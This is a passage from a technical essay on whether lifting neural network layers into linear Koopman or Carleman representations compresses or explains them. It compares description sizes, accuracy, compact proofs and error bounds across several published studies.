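A matters more when many functions share the same g_x and g_y. Berman and colleagues use a different matrix for each time step of their image generator and for each painting style. g_x and g_y could still absorb one of these matrices, but the same change of coordinates would apply to all the others, so the relations between the matrices would remain. For example, the difference between two style matrices describes how the styles differ in shared coordinates. Berman and colleagues note that restricting the matrices to be diagonal would greatly reduce what such a family could express.

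### The Koopman autoencoder's encoder and decoder

The Koopman autoencoder trained on MNIST has an encoder and a decoder that are themselves MLPs, each with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Its 800-by-800 matrix K is between them. Leaving out the constants, the surrogate computes

D2 σ(D1 K E2 σ(E1 x)),

where E1 and E2 are the encoder's weight matrices, D1 and D2 are the decoder's, and σ is a variant of ReLU. D1, K and E2 are next to each other, so they multiply into a single matrix. The surrogate is therefore an ordinary MLP with two hidden layers. If having a matrix in the middle made a network linear, every MLP with two hidden layers would be linear.

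K differs from any other weight matrix because of how the autoencoder was trained. The reconstruction and linearity terms are constraints that give K a meaning D1KE2 lacks in a typical network. But finding out what one of the 800 observables represents still requires interpreting an MLP, which was the original problem.

This objection doesn't apply to DMD without a lift. Kayal and Dashti fit their matrix directly to a language model's hidden states, so the nonlinearity appears as error instead of moving into a lift.

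### Layers that act only once

The usual benefit of a lift is that applying the map repeatedly becomes as easy as raising a matrix to a power. But a layer in an ordinary feedforward network acts only once on each input before passing the result to a different layer. Aswani and colleagues acknowledge this, and insert their extra layers partly because DMD works better with more steps.

This also makes trivial lifts harder to exclude. A linear form for a repeatedly applied map requires a closed dictionary, and (x, f(x)) usually isn't closed because f(f(x)) is usually not a linear combination of x and f(x). *Practical Guidelines for Data-driven Identification of Lifted Linear Predictors for Control* (2024) notes that only some systems have a finite closed dictionary that also contains the state. Finding one is therefore a discovery about the system. A single layer doesn't need closure, so even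 the trivial lift (x, f(x)) gives it a linear form.

Many layers also have outputs of a different length from their inputs. Mezić extends Koopman theory to such "static" maps between different spaces, so the operator still exists. But it takes functions of the output to functions of the input, so it can't be applied twice and has no eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only scales, which makes sense only if inputs and outputs belong to the same space. Singular values still exist, since every matrix has them.

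Even when the lengths match, the eigenvalues may be meaningless. Suppose a layer copies each of its two inputs to the corresponding output. Its matrix is the identity, with eigenvalues 1 and 1. Listing the outputs in the opposite order and adjusting the next layer's weights to match doesn't change the function the network computes, but it changes the eigenvalues to 1 and −1. The singular values remain 1 and 1.

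The residual stream of a transformer avoids this problem because all the layers read from and write to the same coordinates. But the layers have different weights, so Kim and colleagues estimate a separate matrix for each one. Kayal and Dashti fit one matrix to all the layers, and the formal definition in *Intrinsic Structure* also uses one map for all depths.

A simple example shows what can go wrong with a single matrix. Suppose that one layer doubles a number and the next halves it, so that x becomes 2x and then x again. The single multiplier k that best fits both steps minimizes

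(2x − kx)² + (x − 2kx)²,

which gives k = 0.8. Applied twice, it predicts 0.64x instead of x. Someone who interpreted 0.8 as an eigenvalue would conclude that the signal fades by a fifth at each layer, although it doesn't fade at all over the two layers. Separate matrices would be exact here, but in general one can't find the eigenvalues of a product of matrices by multiplying their separate eigenvalues.

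The eigenvalues in the delay-coordinate experiments are even harder to interpret, because ten of the eleven steps in each trajectory belong to inserted layers. Aswani and colleagues found that longer delays improved accuracy and moved the eigenvalues toward the unit circle, where patterns neither grow nor fade. Fitting to more trajectories also improved accuracy but left fewer eigenvalues on the circle. They warn that accuracy and the number of eigenvalues near the circle don't always increase together.

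The objection does not apply to recurrent networks, because they use the same weights at every time step. This gives each eigenvalue a clear meaning. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.9 belongs to a pattern that loses a tenth of its strength at each step, and about half after seven steps. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) fits linear models of this kind to long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common recurrent type. It uses a version of DMD that allows for outside inputs, since a recurrent network receives new data as it runs. The objection also does not apply to weight-tied networks, which use one layer several times in succession, for the same reason.

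### When a lift is informative

The trivial lift is uninformative because it works for every function. If a lift works only for some functions, its success is evidence about the layer. There are four ways to make a lift more informative in this sense, or at least more useful.

One safeguard is to fix the observables before looking at the layer, so that the fit can fail. Sugishita and colleagues' quadratic fit could have failed on their digit classifier, so its success was evidence about the network. The dictionary also has to be small compared with the data, since a fit with as many observables as examples can usually match any outputs. Their main experiment had over 30 images per observable, even with the largest dictionary.

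Another is to share one lift between several layers or functions, so that it can't be tailored to each of them. The Linearizer does this with painting styles, using a different matrix for each style but the same two networks for all of them. The more matrices share those networks, the less the networks can encode of any one style.

A lift can also look small when one counts only the numbers it adds. The trivial lift adds as many numbers as the layer has outputs, and the MNIST autoencoder adds even fewer. This count leaves out the description of ψ, which takes over a million weights for the autoencoder's encoder but only a few words for the rule "all products of two inputs".

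Finally, the observables can be ones that people already understand, in which case moving the nonlinearity into the lift matters much less. A product of elevation and slope is easy to understand in a model of forest cover, but a product of two entries in a language model's residual stream usually isn't, because the entries have no known meaning.

The table shows how the earlier proposals compare.

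| Lift | Fixed in advance | Shared | Few observables | Familiar observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products of inputs | Yes | Yes | Only for narrow layers | If the inputs are |
| Gaussian bumps | Partly, since the centers come from data | Within one stretch of a network | Adjustable | No |
| Delay coordinates | No | No | Ten states per stack | No |
| Koopman autoencoder | No | Within one stretch of a network | Yes | No |
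| Linearizer, one function | No | No | Yes | No |
| Linearizer, family of functions | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Products of inputs hold up best against this objection, whether researchers fit the coefficients to data or calculate them from the weights. Their main weakness is that a wide layer has so many of them.

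## How large the lifted description is

It is easy to count the products that a polynomial lift needs. Treat a product with fewer than d factors as having extra factors of 1, so that every product has exactly d. Each one then corresponds to a row of d circles and n slashes, in which the slashes separate the 1s from the x1s, the x1s from the x2s, and so on. With two inputs and d = 2, for example, /o/o is x1x2 and o//o is x2. A row has n + d positions, and choosing the d positions for the circles determines the product. The number of monomials up to degree d in n variables is therefore

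C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!).

| Inputs | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 10,626 |
| 768 | 296,065 | 76 million | 14.7 billion |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.5 billion | 11.8 trillion |

The first row is the digit classifier of Sugishita and colleagues. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and 4,096 is a common width for language models with about 8 billion parameters. When n is large, the number of observables is close to nᵈ/d!, so doubling the width multiplies it by about four at degree 2 and eight at degree 3.

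### Coefficients and weights

The matrix needs one coefficient for each pair of observable and output. For a quadratic map with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, that is about 227 million coefficients. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights, so the quadratic description is about 48 times as large as the layer. It may also be inaccurate, since a quadratic only approximates this kind of layer.

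A full quadratic map grows faster than the layer as the layer gets wider. An MLP with n inputs, n outputs and 4n neurons has about 8n² weights, while a full quadratic map has about n³/2 coefficients, so the map is roughly n/16 times as large as the layer. At 4,096 inputs, it is about 256 times as large. The map is smaller than the layer only when there are fewer than about 14 inputs.

These figures cover only the columns of the matrix that predict the layer's outputs. Chaining lifted layers requires predicting all the observables. For 296,065 observables, that takes a square matrix with about 88 billion entries, compared with about 124 million parameters in all of GPT-2 small.

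Many of the coefficients might be close to zero, so a sparse matrix could be much shorter. But to get below 4.7 million coefficients, one would have to discard about 98% of the 227 million. One would also have to record which products the remaining ones belong to.

Other exact descriptions of ReLU layers have a similar problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts the on-off patterns of the MLP neurons in a two-layer transformer. Each pattern gives the MLP a different linear formula. Each MLP has only 256 active neurons, but in a sample of 220,738 inputs, the first MLP had 67,313 distinct patterns and the second had 145,834. A list of the second MLP's formulas would therefore be about two-thirds as long as a list of the inputs.

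### Depth

Degrees multiply when layers are chained, so L layers of degree d generally reach degree dᴸ. GPT-2 small has 12 MLPs. If each were quadratic, together they would reach degree 4,096, even without the attention steps. The number of monomials up to that degree in 768 variables has more than 900 digits.

The digit classifier shows a way to avoid this growth. Replacing each of its four ReLU layers with a quadratic and multiplying everything out would give a polynomial of degree 16 in 20 variables, which can have about 7.3 billion terms. Sugishita and colleagues instead fitted one matrix to the whole stretch of layers, and degree 3 was enough to match the network's accuracy. A polynomial fitted to several layers at once can be much smaller than one built by combining a polynomial for each layer, if the high-degree terms contribute little on realistic inputs.

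### The digit classifier

Even degree 3 gives a large description for such a small network. Each of the four layers has a 20-by-20 weight matrix and 20 constants, so together they have 4 × 420 = 1,680 parameters. The table compares this count with the sizes of the matrices that Sugishita and colleagues used as replacements. For the Gaussian dictionaries, the table also counts the centers, which take 20 numbers each.

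| Middle layers | Parameters | Relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,680 | 1 |
| Linear | 420 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic | 4,620 | 2.75 |
| Gaussian, 231 observables | about 8,800 | 5 |
| Cubic | 35,420 | 21 |
| Gaussian, 1,771 observables | about 70,000 | 42 |

Only the linear map is smaller than the original, and it loses about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The two replacements that match the original's accuracy are 21 and 42 times as large.

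This comparison slightly overstates the relative size of the lifted description. The network's output layer is also linear, so, as Kimura and Ohkubo point out, one can multiply it into the Koopman matrix. The cubic replacement then has 17,710 coefficients, which is still about nine times the 1,890 parameters in the layers it replaces.

Kimura and Ohkubo also found a better way to fit the matrix. They reduce each image to its 20 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and apply the polynomial dictionary to those. They then train the matrix by knowledge distillation, which mainly rewards it for giving each digit a similar probability to the original network's. It also rewards correct labels. The averages over ten runs on MNIST were:

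| Dictionary | Least squares | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, 231 observables | 93.96% | 95.98% |
| Cubic, 1,771 observables | 95.89% | 96.77% |
| Original network | 95.88% | 95.88% |

With distillation, the quadratic dictionary is enough. Its matrix has 2,310 coefficients, about 22% more than the 1,890 parameters it replaces, and the principal components take about as much storage as the original network's first layer. This is the most favorable size comparison for a polynomial lift of a trained MLP. But the higher accuracies come partly from using the correct labels, so they don't show that the matrix faithfully copies the network.

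Kimura and Ohkubo also imitated ResNet18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters. Their model, which uses 40 principal components and a quadratic dictionary, needs only about 40,000 numbers, but it was less accurate than ResNet18 on both MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The reduction in size is large, but the small network reached 95.88% with fewer than 18,000 parameters, which suggests that ResNet18 is much larger than MNIST requires. An ordinary small network distilled from ResNet18 would be a useful comparison.

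Their main aim was to run networks on optical hardware, which multiplies matrices efficiently but handles nonlinear functions poorly. A larger model could be worthwhile for that purpose, but it is harder to justify as an explanation.

### Comparison with pruning

Sugishita and colleagues compared their method with pruning, the usual way to shrink a network, which removes the weights that seem to matter least. They tested unstructured pruning, which sets individual small weights to zero, and structured pruning, which removes whole rows or columns. For the lift, they used Gaussian dictionaries with up to 120 observables and kept only the largest singular values of the fitted matrix. They measured size by the compression ratio, which is the number of parameters in the compressed middle layers divided by the original number.

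At compression ratios below one half, the lift was more accurate than either kind of pruning, reaching about 80% accuracy at ratios between 0.2 and 0.4. But the plain linear map, with no lift, has an accuracy of 79.71% at a ratio of 0.25, so this result is weak evidence that a lift can compress a network. These ratios also leave few parameters for nonlinearity. A ratio of one half allows 840 parameters, which is enough for the linear part and only about 10 to 15 Gaussians.

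The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning, a short period of extra training after compression. Five more passes through the training data greatly improved the pruned networks. The lift then did about as well as structured pruning at ratios below 0.4 and worse than both kinds of pruning at higher ratios.

Sugishita and colleagues suggest that the low-rank form of the matrix may not suit fine-tuning. They also held the centers and widths of the Gaussians fixed, so training those might help. They say they weren't trying to find the best pruning method, and they conclude only that the lift is comparable to conventional methods at high compression. But fine-tuning is common after pruning, so the results after fine-tuning are more relevant.

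### Learned lifts

The size of a learned lift includes its encoder and decoder. For the MNIST Koopman autoencoder, which has 800 observables, the parameters are:

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 1.59 million |
| Koopman matrix | 0.64 million |
| Decoder | 1.59 million |
| Total | 3.81 million |

The four residual blocks being replaced have states of 784 numbers. They have about 2.5 million parameters if each block has one weight matrix, or about 4.9 million if each has two. The published description of the network fits either reading, so the autoencoder is about 50% larger than the blocks with one matrix per block, or about 20% smaller with two.

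For the Yin-Yang task, the autoencoder is larger in both cases. It has about 2,300 parameters, while the four blocks have 440 or 880.

The Koopman matrix alone, with 640,000 entries, is smaller than the MNIST blocks. Someone who understood the 800 observables could reasonably count only the matrix, but for now the encoder is the only definition of those observables.

### Smaller ways to store a lift

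The counts above assume that someone writes out every coefficient. There are three main ways to avoid doing so.

Sugishita and colleagues used tensor trains for their largest dictionaries. A dictionary of every product in which each of the 20 variables has a power of at most 4 contains 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, observables. But for any one image, each observable is a product of one entry from (1, x1, x1², x1³, x1⁴), one from the same list for x2, and so on, so twenty lists of five numbers determine all 95 trillion values.

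A tensor train extends this idea to sums of many such products. It stores one block of numbers for each variable, and multiplying one slice from each block gives one entry of the full table. The storage grows linearly with the number of variables and quadratically with the blocks' width, while the full table grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The full Koopman matrix for this dictionary would take 7.2×10¹⁹ GB. The tensor train took about 1.5 GB, which made the calculation possible. But 1.5 GB holds about 190 million numbers, over 100,000 times as many as the original layers have. The data used for the fit, 10,000 pairs of 20-number states, contain only 400,000 numbers. Predictions were also slow, each taking about 0.7 seconds with powers up to 3 in what Sugishita and colleagues call naive code.

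Low rank helps less because it doesn't shorten the matrix's long side, which is the main source of its size. If ten singular values were enough for the cubic dictionary, as they roughly were for the Gaussian ones, one could replace its 1,771-by-20 matrix with a 1,771-by-10 matrix and a 10-by-20 matrix. This would reduce the number of coefficients from 35,420 to 17,910, still more than ten times the size of the original layers.

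It is also possible to store a quadratic approximation neuron by neuron. Belrose and Rigg count the coefficients of a degree-n approximant as dkⁿ, for k inputs and d neurons. For the MLP in GPT-2 small, this gives about 1.8 billion at degree 2. (The figure is higher than 227 million because it has a row for every neuron and counts x1x2 and x2x1 separately.) But a neuron depends on the input only through the single number u = w·x + b, where w is its row of W1 and b its constant. If the inputs follow one Gaussian distribution, the best quadratic approximation of the neuron is just a quadratic in u. For example, when u has mean 0 and variance 1,

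ReLU(u) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5u + 0.2u².

Each neuron therefore needs only three new numbers besides its existing weights. For 3,072 neurons, that adds 9,216 numbers, for a total of about 4.7 million instead of 227 million. This avoids the extra growth with width but gives up most of the lift. The result is the original layer with a parabola in place of each ReLU, so it still has to be interpreted neuron by neuron.

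The neuron-by-neuron form can still be useful for questions about one output. The quadratic formula for a single output has 296,065 coefficients, about a sixteenth of the size of the layer, and these can be calculated from the stored neurons when needed. The lifted description is therefore compact for a few outputs or directions of interest, but not for the whole layer.

### Proof length as a measure of compression

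Counting parameters ignores accuracy, so a description can look short because it is wrong. It also ignores how much work the description saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that accounts for both. They turn an explanation of a network into a proof of a lower bound on the network's performance, then judge the explanation by the length of the proof and the strength of the bound.

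The proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any weights. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the amount of arithmetic the program does. The program has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess both accuracy and simplicity.

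One can always prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network. A bound of 0% requires no work, and running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy. If the network is perfectly accurate, running it on half of the inputs proves that it is at least 50% accurate, so the bound grows linearly with the work. Gross explained to Filan that an explanation shows understanding if it proves a higher bound than this for the same amount of work.

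Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers without MLPs. Each model takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The table shows average results for three of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the detailed explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

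The middle proof uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. This reduces the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The last proof also uses the finding that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. It is shorter by another factor of 16, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation isn't completely accurate.

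The savings grow with the number of inputs. Gross told Filan that checking every input for a model that compares 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

Lifts do better on this measure than on parameter count. Gross pointed out that a proof compresses the work of running the network on all its inputs, so a good explanation can have more parameters than the network. For example, suppose someone wants the average output over a dataset of a bilinear layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 neurons. Running the layer's three weight matrices takes about 7.1 million multiplications per input. With the exact quadratic lift, one can average the roughly 295,000 pairwise products of input coordinates over the data and then apply the 227 million coefficients once. The lift takes fewer multiplications for any dataset with more than about 33 inputs, although it is much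 larger than the layer. An average output is much easier to calculate than an accuracy, but the example shows how a longer description can save computation.

The method also shows why chaining approximations is difficult. If we don't know how errors in different parts of a network interact, the proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. In an example from the 2024 slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, an error term for a product of matrices has an exact size of about 1.8, but a bound built up one matrix at a time is about 97. The slides also list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem. Proofs based on truncated lifts of several layers would probably have the same problem.

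The accuracies reported for fitted Koopman matrices come from test sets, so they do not measure worst-case performance. Turning one of these matrices into a compact proof would be a much harder test.

### Modular addition

Yip and colleagues applied this measure to a ReLU layer. Their transformer has one layer with 512 neurons, and it adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. The embedding places each number on several circles, like a hand on a clock with 59 marks. On one circle, the hand for a points in the direction (cos ka, sin ka), where k is the angle between the positions of successive numbers. The MLP receives the average of the hands for a and b:

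u = r · (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = k(a + b)/2 and r = cos(k(a − b)/2).

The angle θ is half the angle for a + b, so the MLP has to double it. Earlier researchers ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it does, but this doesn't explain how.

Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond mainly to one circle. Each has an angle φᵢ that determines which inputs activate it, and its effect on the output depends on an angle that is almost exactly 2φᵢ. Leaving out a scale factor that the neurons share, neuron i adds a multiple of

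ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the score for each possible answer c. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral over all angles from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve.

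Although Yip and colleagues don't describe it this way, their result amounts to a very small lift. If u1 and u2 are the entries of u, then with the scale factor restored, the integral is a weighted sum of just two observables:

(u1² − u2²)/‖u‖ and 2u1u2/‖u‖.

The main model uses four circles, so eight observables replace 512 neurons. These observables are nearly quadratic, but they involve division by ‖u‖, so no polynomial dictionary contains them exactly. A standard quadratic dictionary on the model's 128-number state would have 8,385 observables and still not contain them exactly. The compact lift came from studying the trained weights closely, and a generic dictionary would be unlikely to include it.

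The explanation is incomplete, because the four integrals account for 86% of the variance in the model's scores, while a similar formula without the scale factor accounts for 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker responses in the same neurons at twice the main frequency. These weaker responses help the model when cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero and the main signal is weak.

To prove that the integral is a good description, they bounded the error of each rectangle. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the error at any point is at most twice the distance to the angle where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these errors takes an amount of work proportional to the number of neurons, without running the model on any of its 3,481 pairs of inputs. The results for the four circles, as fractions of the integral's average size, were:

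| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 or more would be useless. These bounds are smaller, but they are still 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. They also cover only the absolute-value term in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, because Yip and colleagues handled the linear term separately.

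The result holds for many similar models, but not all. Of 151 models trained from different random starting points, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched, and Yip and colleagues calculated bounds for those. The actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the circles in these models. The median bound for that group was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a method that didn't use the integral.

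Gross suggested to Filan that the argument depends more on symmetry than on the details of ReLU. The MLP treats many pairs of numbers the same way, so a proof can handle them together. Language models might treat synonyms similarly, and Gross hoped to use such symmetries to build a general procedure for compressing nonlinearities. By the 2025 interview, the work on language models had been under way for about four weeks.

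### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would use an MLP layer from a language model, such as one of the 4.7-million-weight layers in GPT-2 small. Researchers would fit lifts of several sizes and count every number needed to run them, including any encoder, decoder or centers. They would compare each lift with a pruned and fine-tuned copy of the layer and with a narrower MLP trained to imitate the layer, both the same size as the lift. They would then measure how closely each one reproduces the original layer's outputs on new text.

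If a lift smaller than the layer were the most faithful of the three, that would be strong evidence that lifting compresses. If the narrower MLP were more faithful than the lift at every size, lifting would be a poor way to shorten the layer's description, and the case for it would have to be that its matrix is easier to read. A compact proof could also settle the question in favor of lifting, even if the lift had more parameters than the layer. The proof would have to give a useful bound with much less computation than running the layer on every input, and it would have to do so for a layer without the special structure of modular addition.

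## How accurate a finite lift is, in one layer and across several

To compare a lift with a pruned layer or a narrower MLP, we need a measure of how well each matches the original layer. The choice of measure matters because a lift with a small average error can still be badly wrong on some inputs. Errors can also grow when one lifted layer feeds another.

### Average error for one ReLU

Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Then ReLU(x) has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and its square has mean ½, so its variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. A good approximation should explain most of this variance.

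The best line has slope ½, the probability that the neuron is on. The line's variance is ¼, so it explains 0.25/0.341, or 73%, of the variance in the neuron's output.

To get the best quadratic, add a multiple of x² − 1, which has mean zero and is uncorrelated with x. The average of ReLU(x)(x² − 1) is 0.399 and the average of (x² − 1)² is 2, so least squares gives a coefficient of 0.399/2, or about 0.199. The new term has variance 2 × 0.199², or about 0.080, which raises the explained share to 0.330/0.341, or 97%. Collecting the terms gives

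ReLU(x) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x²,

which is also what the method of Belrose and Rigg gives for this neuron.

At x = 6, this formula gives about 10.4 instead of 6. A standard Gaussian exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, so the error hardly affects the average. It would matter much more if the real inputs had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Raising the degree improves the average but makes the problem at x = 6 worse:

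| Degree | Variance explained | Value at x = 6 (should be 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 10.4 |
| 4 | 98.6% | −7.6 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 40.3 |

(Degrees 3 and 5 add nothing, because ReLU(x) is x/2 plus the symmetric function |x|/2.)

The 97% also depends on the neuron being on half the time. A neuron that turns on only when its input is at least two standard deviations above the mean is on for 2.3% of inputs. By the same calculation, the best line explains 9% of this neuron's variance, the best quadratic 35%, and the best quartic 88%. A neuron that responds to something specific is probably off most of the time, so a quadratic lift may be least accurate for the neurons that are easiest to interpret.

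### Worst-case error for one ReLU

Another approach is to limit the inputs to a fixed range, say −1 to 1, and make the largest error as small as possible. The best quadratic is then

1/16 + x/2 + x²/2.

The quadratic's error is 1/16 at −1, 0 and 1, and −1/16 at −½ and ½. No other quadratic has a smaller maximum error. If one did, its difference from this quadratic would change sign between each neighboring pair of those five points. The difference would then have at least four roots, but a nonzero quadratic has at most two.

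For higher degrees n, Sergei Bernstein showed in 1914 that the smallest possible error for |x| on this range is about 0.28/n. Since ReLU(x) is a line plus half of |x|, its error is about 0.14/n. An error of 0.01 therefore requires degree 14, and an error of 0.001 requires about degree 140. For the 20 variables in the digit classifier of Sugishita and colleagues, a full dictionary up to degree 14 would have about 1.4 billion monomials. On the wider range from −6 to 6, every error is six times as large.

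ReLU's error falls slowly as the degree rises because ReLU has a corner at zero. GELU has no corner, so its error eventually falls much faster. But GELU is almost identical to ReLU when its inputs are large, so the benefit may not appear until the degree is already high.

### Internal errors and final answers

Sugishita and colleagues measured both fidelity and accuracy across several layers of a network. Their fitted matrix predicts the 20 numbers in the last middle layer, which they compared with the true values on test images.

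| Dictionary | Average internal error | Relative to linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Monomials up to degree 1 | 6.62 | 100% |
| Monomials up to degree 2 | 3.23 | 49% |
| 231 radial basis functions | 2.38 | 36% |
| Monomials up to degree 3 | 2.00 | 30% |
| 1,771 radial basis functions | 1.32 | 20% |

The quadratic dictionary recovers 87% of the accuracy that the linear fit loses, but removes only about half of the linear fit's internal error. The cubic dictionary matches the original network's accuracy with an internal error of 2.00. Replacing the cubic dictionary with the same number of radial basis functions reduces that error by another third, but raises accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points.

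Sugishita and colleagues saw the same pattern as they added radial basis functions. Accuracy leveled off while a considerable internal error remained. This is possible because the predicted digit depends only on which output is largest. If the correct digit scores 9 and the runner-up scores 4, each score can be wrong by almost 2.5 without changing the prediction.

The internal errors therefore measure fidelity much better, but it is hard to say whether 1.32 is small without knowing the typical size of the 20-number state. Dividing the squared error by the state's variance would make the figure comparable with the 73% and 97% above.

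### Two layers in a row

A lift that is exact for one layer may be inaccurate for two. Let both layers compute

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25x².

With the dictionary (x, x²), a matrix gives the first layer's output exactly. But the second layer also needs the square of that output, which is

f(x)² = 0.25x² + 0.25x³ + 0.0625x⁴.

Truncation drops the last two terms, which leaves the matrix

| | x | x² |
|---|---|---|
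| new x | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| new x² | 0 | 0.25 |

Applying this matrix twice gives 0.25x + 0.1875x². The true result has two more terms, 0.0625x³ and 0.015625x⁴.

One could also fit the matrix with EDMD. With the dictionary (1, x, x²) and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, least squares replaces x³ with 0.6x and x⁴ with about 0.857x² − 0.086 instead of dropping them. The results after two layers are:

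| Input | True value | Truncated matrix | Fitted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02694 | 0.02688 | 0.02942 |
| 1 | 0.5156 | 0.4375 | 0.4871 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 4.36 |

Truncation is extremely accurate near zero and poor elsewhere. The fitted matrix is less accurate than truncation near zero and more accurate at 1, but it is hardly any better at 4, which is far outside the range of the data.

Adding x³ and x⁴ to the dictionary would make two layers exact, but a third layer would need powers up to x⁸. Recomputing x² from the new x after each layer also removes the error, for any number of layers. But this puts a nonlinear step back between the matrices, which is the same as running the original network.

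How fast errors build up depends on whether later layers magnify or shrink them. Suppose each replacement adds an error of at most ε, and each layer magnifies earlier errors by at most a factor of 1.5. After 12 layers, the total could be as large as about 257ε. If each layer instead halves earlier errors, the total stays below 2ε for any number of layers. Error bounds for Carleman linearization also depend on whether earlier errors grow or shrink.

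### Error bounds for Carleman linearization

The best-known bound is by Forets and Pouly. It covers systems of the form x' = F1x + F2(x⊗x). If the size of x is at most α up to time t, truncating at degree N causes an error of at most

α · [α‖F2‖ · (e^(μt) − 1)/μ]^N.

The norm ‖F2‖ measures the strength of the quadratic terms. The logarithmic norm μ bounds how fast the linear part can make any state grow, so if μ is negative, the linear part shrinks every state. With one variable, μ is the coefficient of x. When μ is zero, the fraction equals t.

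If the quantity in square brackets is below 1, the error shrinks exponentially as N increases. For the earlier example x' = −x + x², starting at 0.5 and running for one unit of time, the quantity is 0.316. The bounds for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are 0.158, 0.050 and 0.016. The actual errors are 0.085, 0.027 and 0.008, so the bound is less than twice the error in each case.

When the quantity is above 1, a higher degree can make the approximation worse. A negative μ helps but is not enough to prevent this. For x' = −x − x², μ is negative and every positive starting value decays to zero, but with a starting value of 2 and a running time of one unit, the quantity is 1.26. Truncating at degrees 1 to 4 then gives 0.74, −0.19, 0.98 and −0.51, while the true value is 0.32.

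Small inputs and weak nonlinearity are the same condition. Measuring x in units twice as large halves α and doubles ‖F2‖, so only their product matters. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found numerically that errors were smaller for starting values near zero, and that they fell further at higher degrees wherever the truncation converged.

Much of the recent interest in such bounds comes from quantum computing, because quantum computers are better suited to large linear systems than to nonlinear ones. *Quantum algorithms for general nonlinear dynamics based on the Carleman embedding* (Jennings, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems in three earlier convergence proofs, including the one behind a prominent 2021 quantum algorithm. It then proves that the error shrinks exponentially with the degree in three kinds of system, if the nonlinearity is weak enough.

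In the first kind, the linear part eventually makes every state decay to zero, which is a weaker requirement than a negative μ. For example, a damped oscillator loses energy over time, but its μ is zero in the usual coordinates. The older condition based on μ therefore gives no guarantee for an oscillator with a quadratic force, however weak the force. Jennings and colleagues handle this case by measuring the state's size in a way that makes it always shrink.

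In the second kind of system, some quantities stay constant or oscillate forever, while the rest decay. The third kind is nonresonant, meaning that no eigenvalue of F1 is a sum of two or more of its eigenvalues, with repeats allowed. For example, eigenvalues of −1 and −2 are resonant because −2 = (−1) + (−1). Nonresonant systems don't need to lose energy, but their quadratic terms must be small compared with the distance from the nearest resonance.

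*New convergence results for Carleman linearization* (Boreale and Collodi, 2026) improves on Forets and Pouly's bound for polynomial systems of degree above two. Forets and Pouly first convert these systems to quadratic ones, which loosens the bound. Boreale and Collodi work with the original polynomial and track how many nonlinear steps an error needs to reach the variable of interest. On two standard oscillators with cubic terms, their bounds are tighter and guarantee convergence over a longer time. For quadratic systems, their condition for convergence is essentially the same as before.

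### Applying the bounds to residual networks

All these bounds are for differential equations. The closest match among neural networks is a residual network, whose layers resemble short time steps of a differential equation if their updates are small. The match is inexact because squaring x plus an update also produces the square of the update, which has no counterpart in Carleman's equations. The weights also differ from layer to layer, and most layers contain nonpolynomial functions.

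As a rough guide, suppose the updates are quadratic, each layer counts as one unit of time, and α‖F2‖ is 0.1. This means that the quadratic part of an update can never exceed a tenth of the largest state. The bound of Forets and Pouly then guarantees convergence for the following number of layers:

| μ per layer | Layers covered |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | No limit |
| −0.05 | 13.9 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
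| 0.5 | 3.6 |

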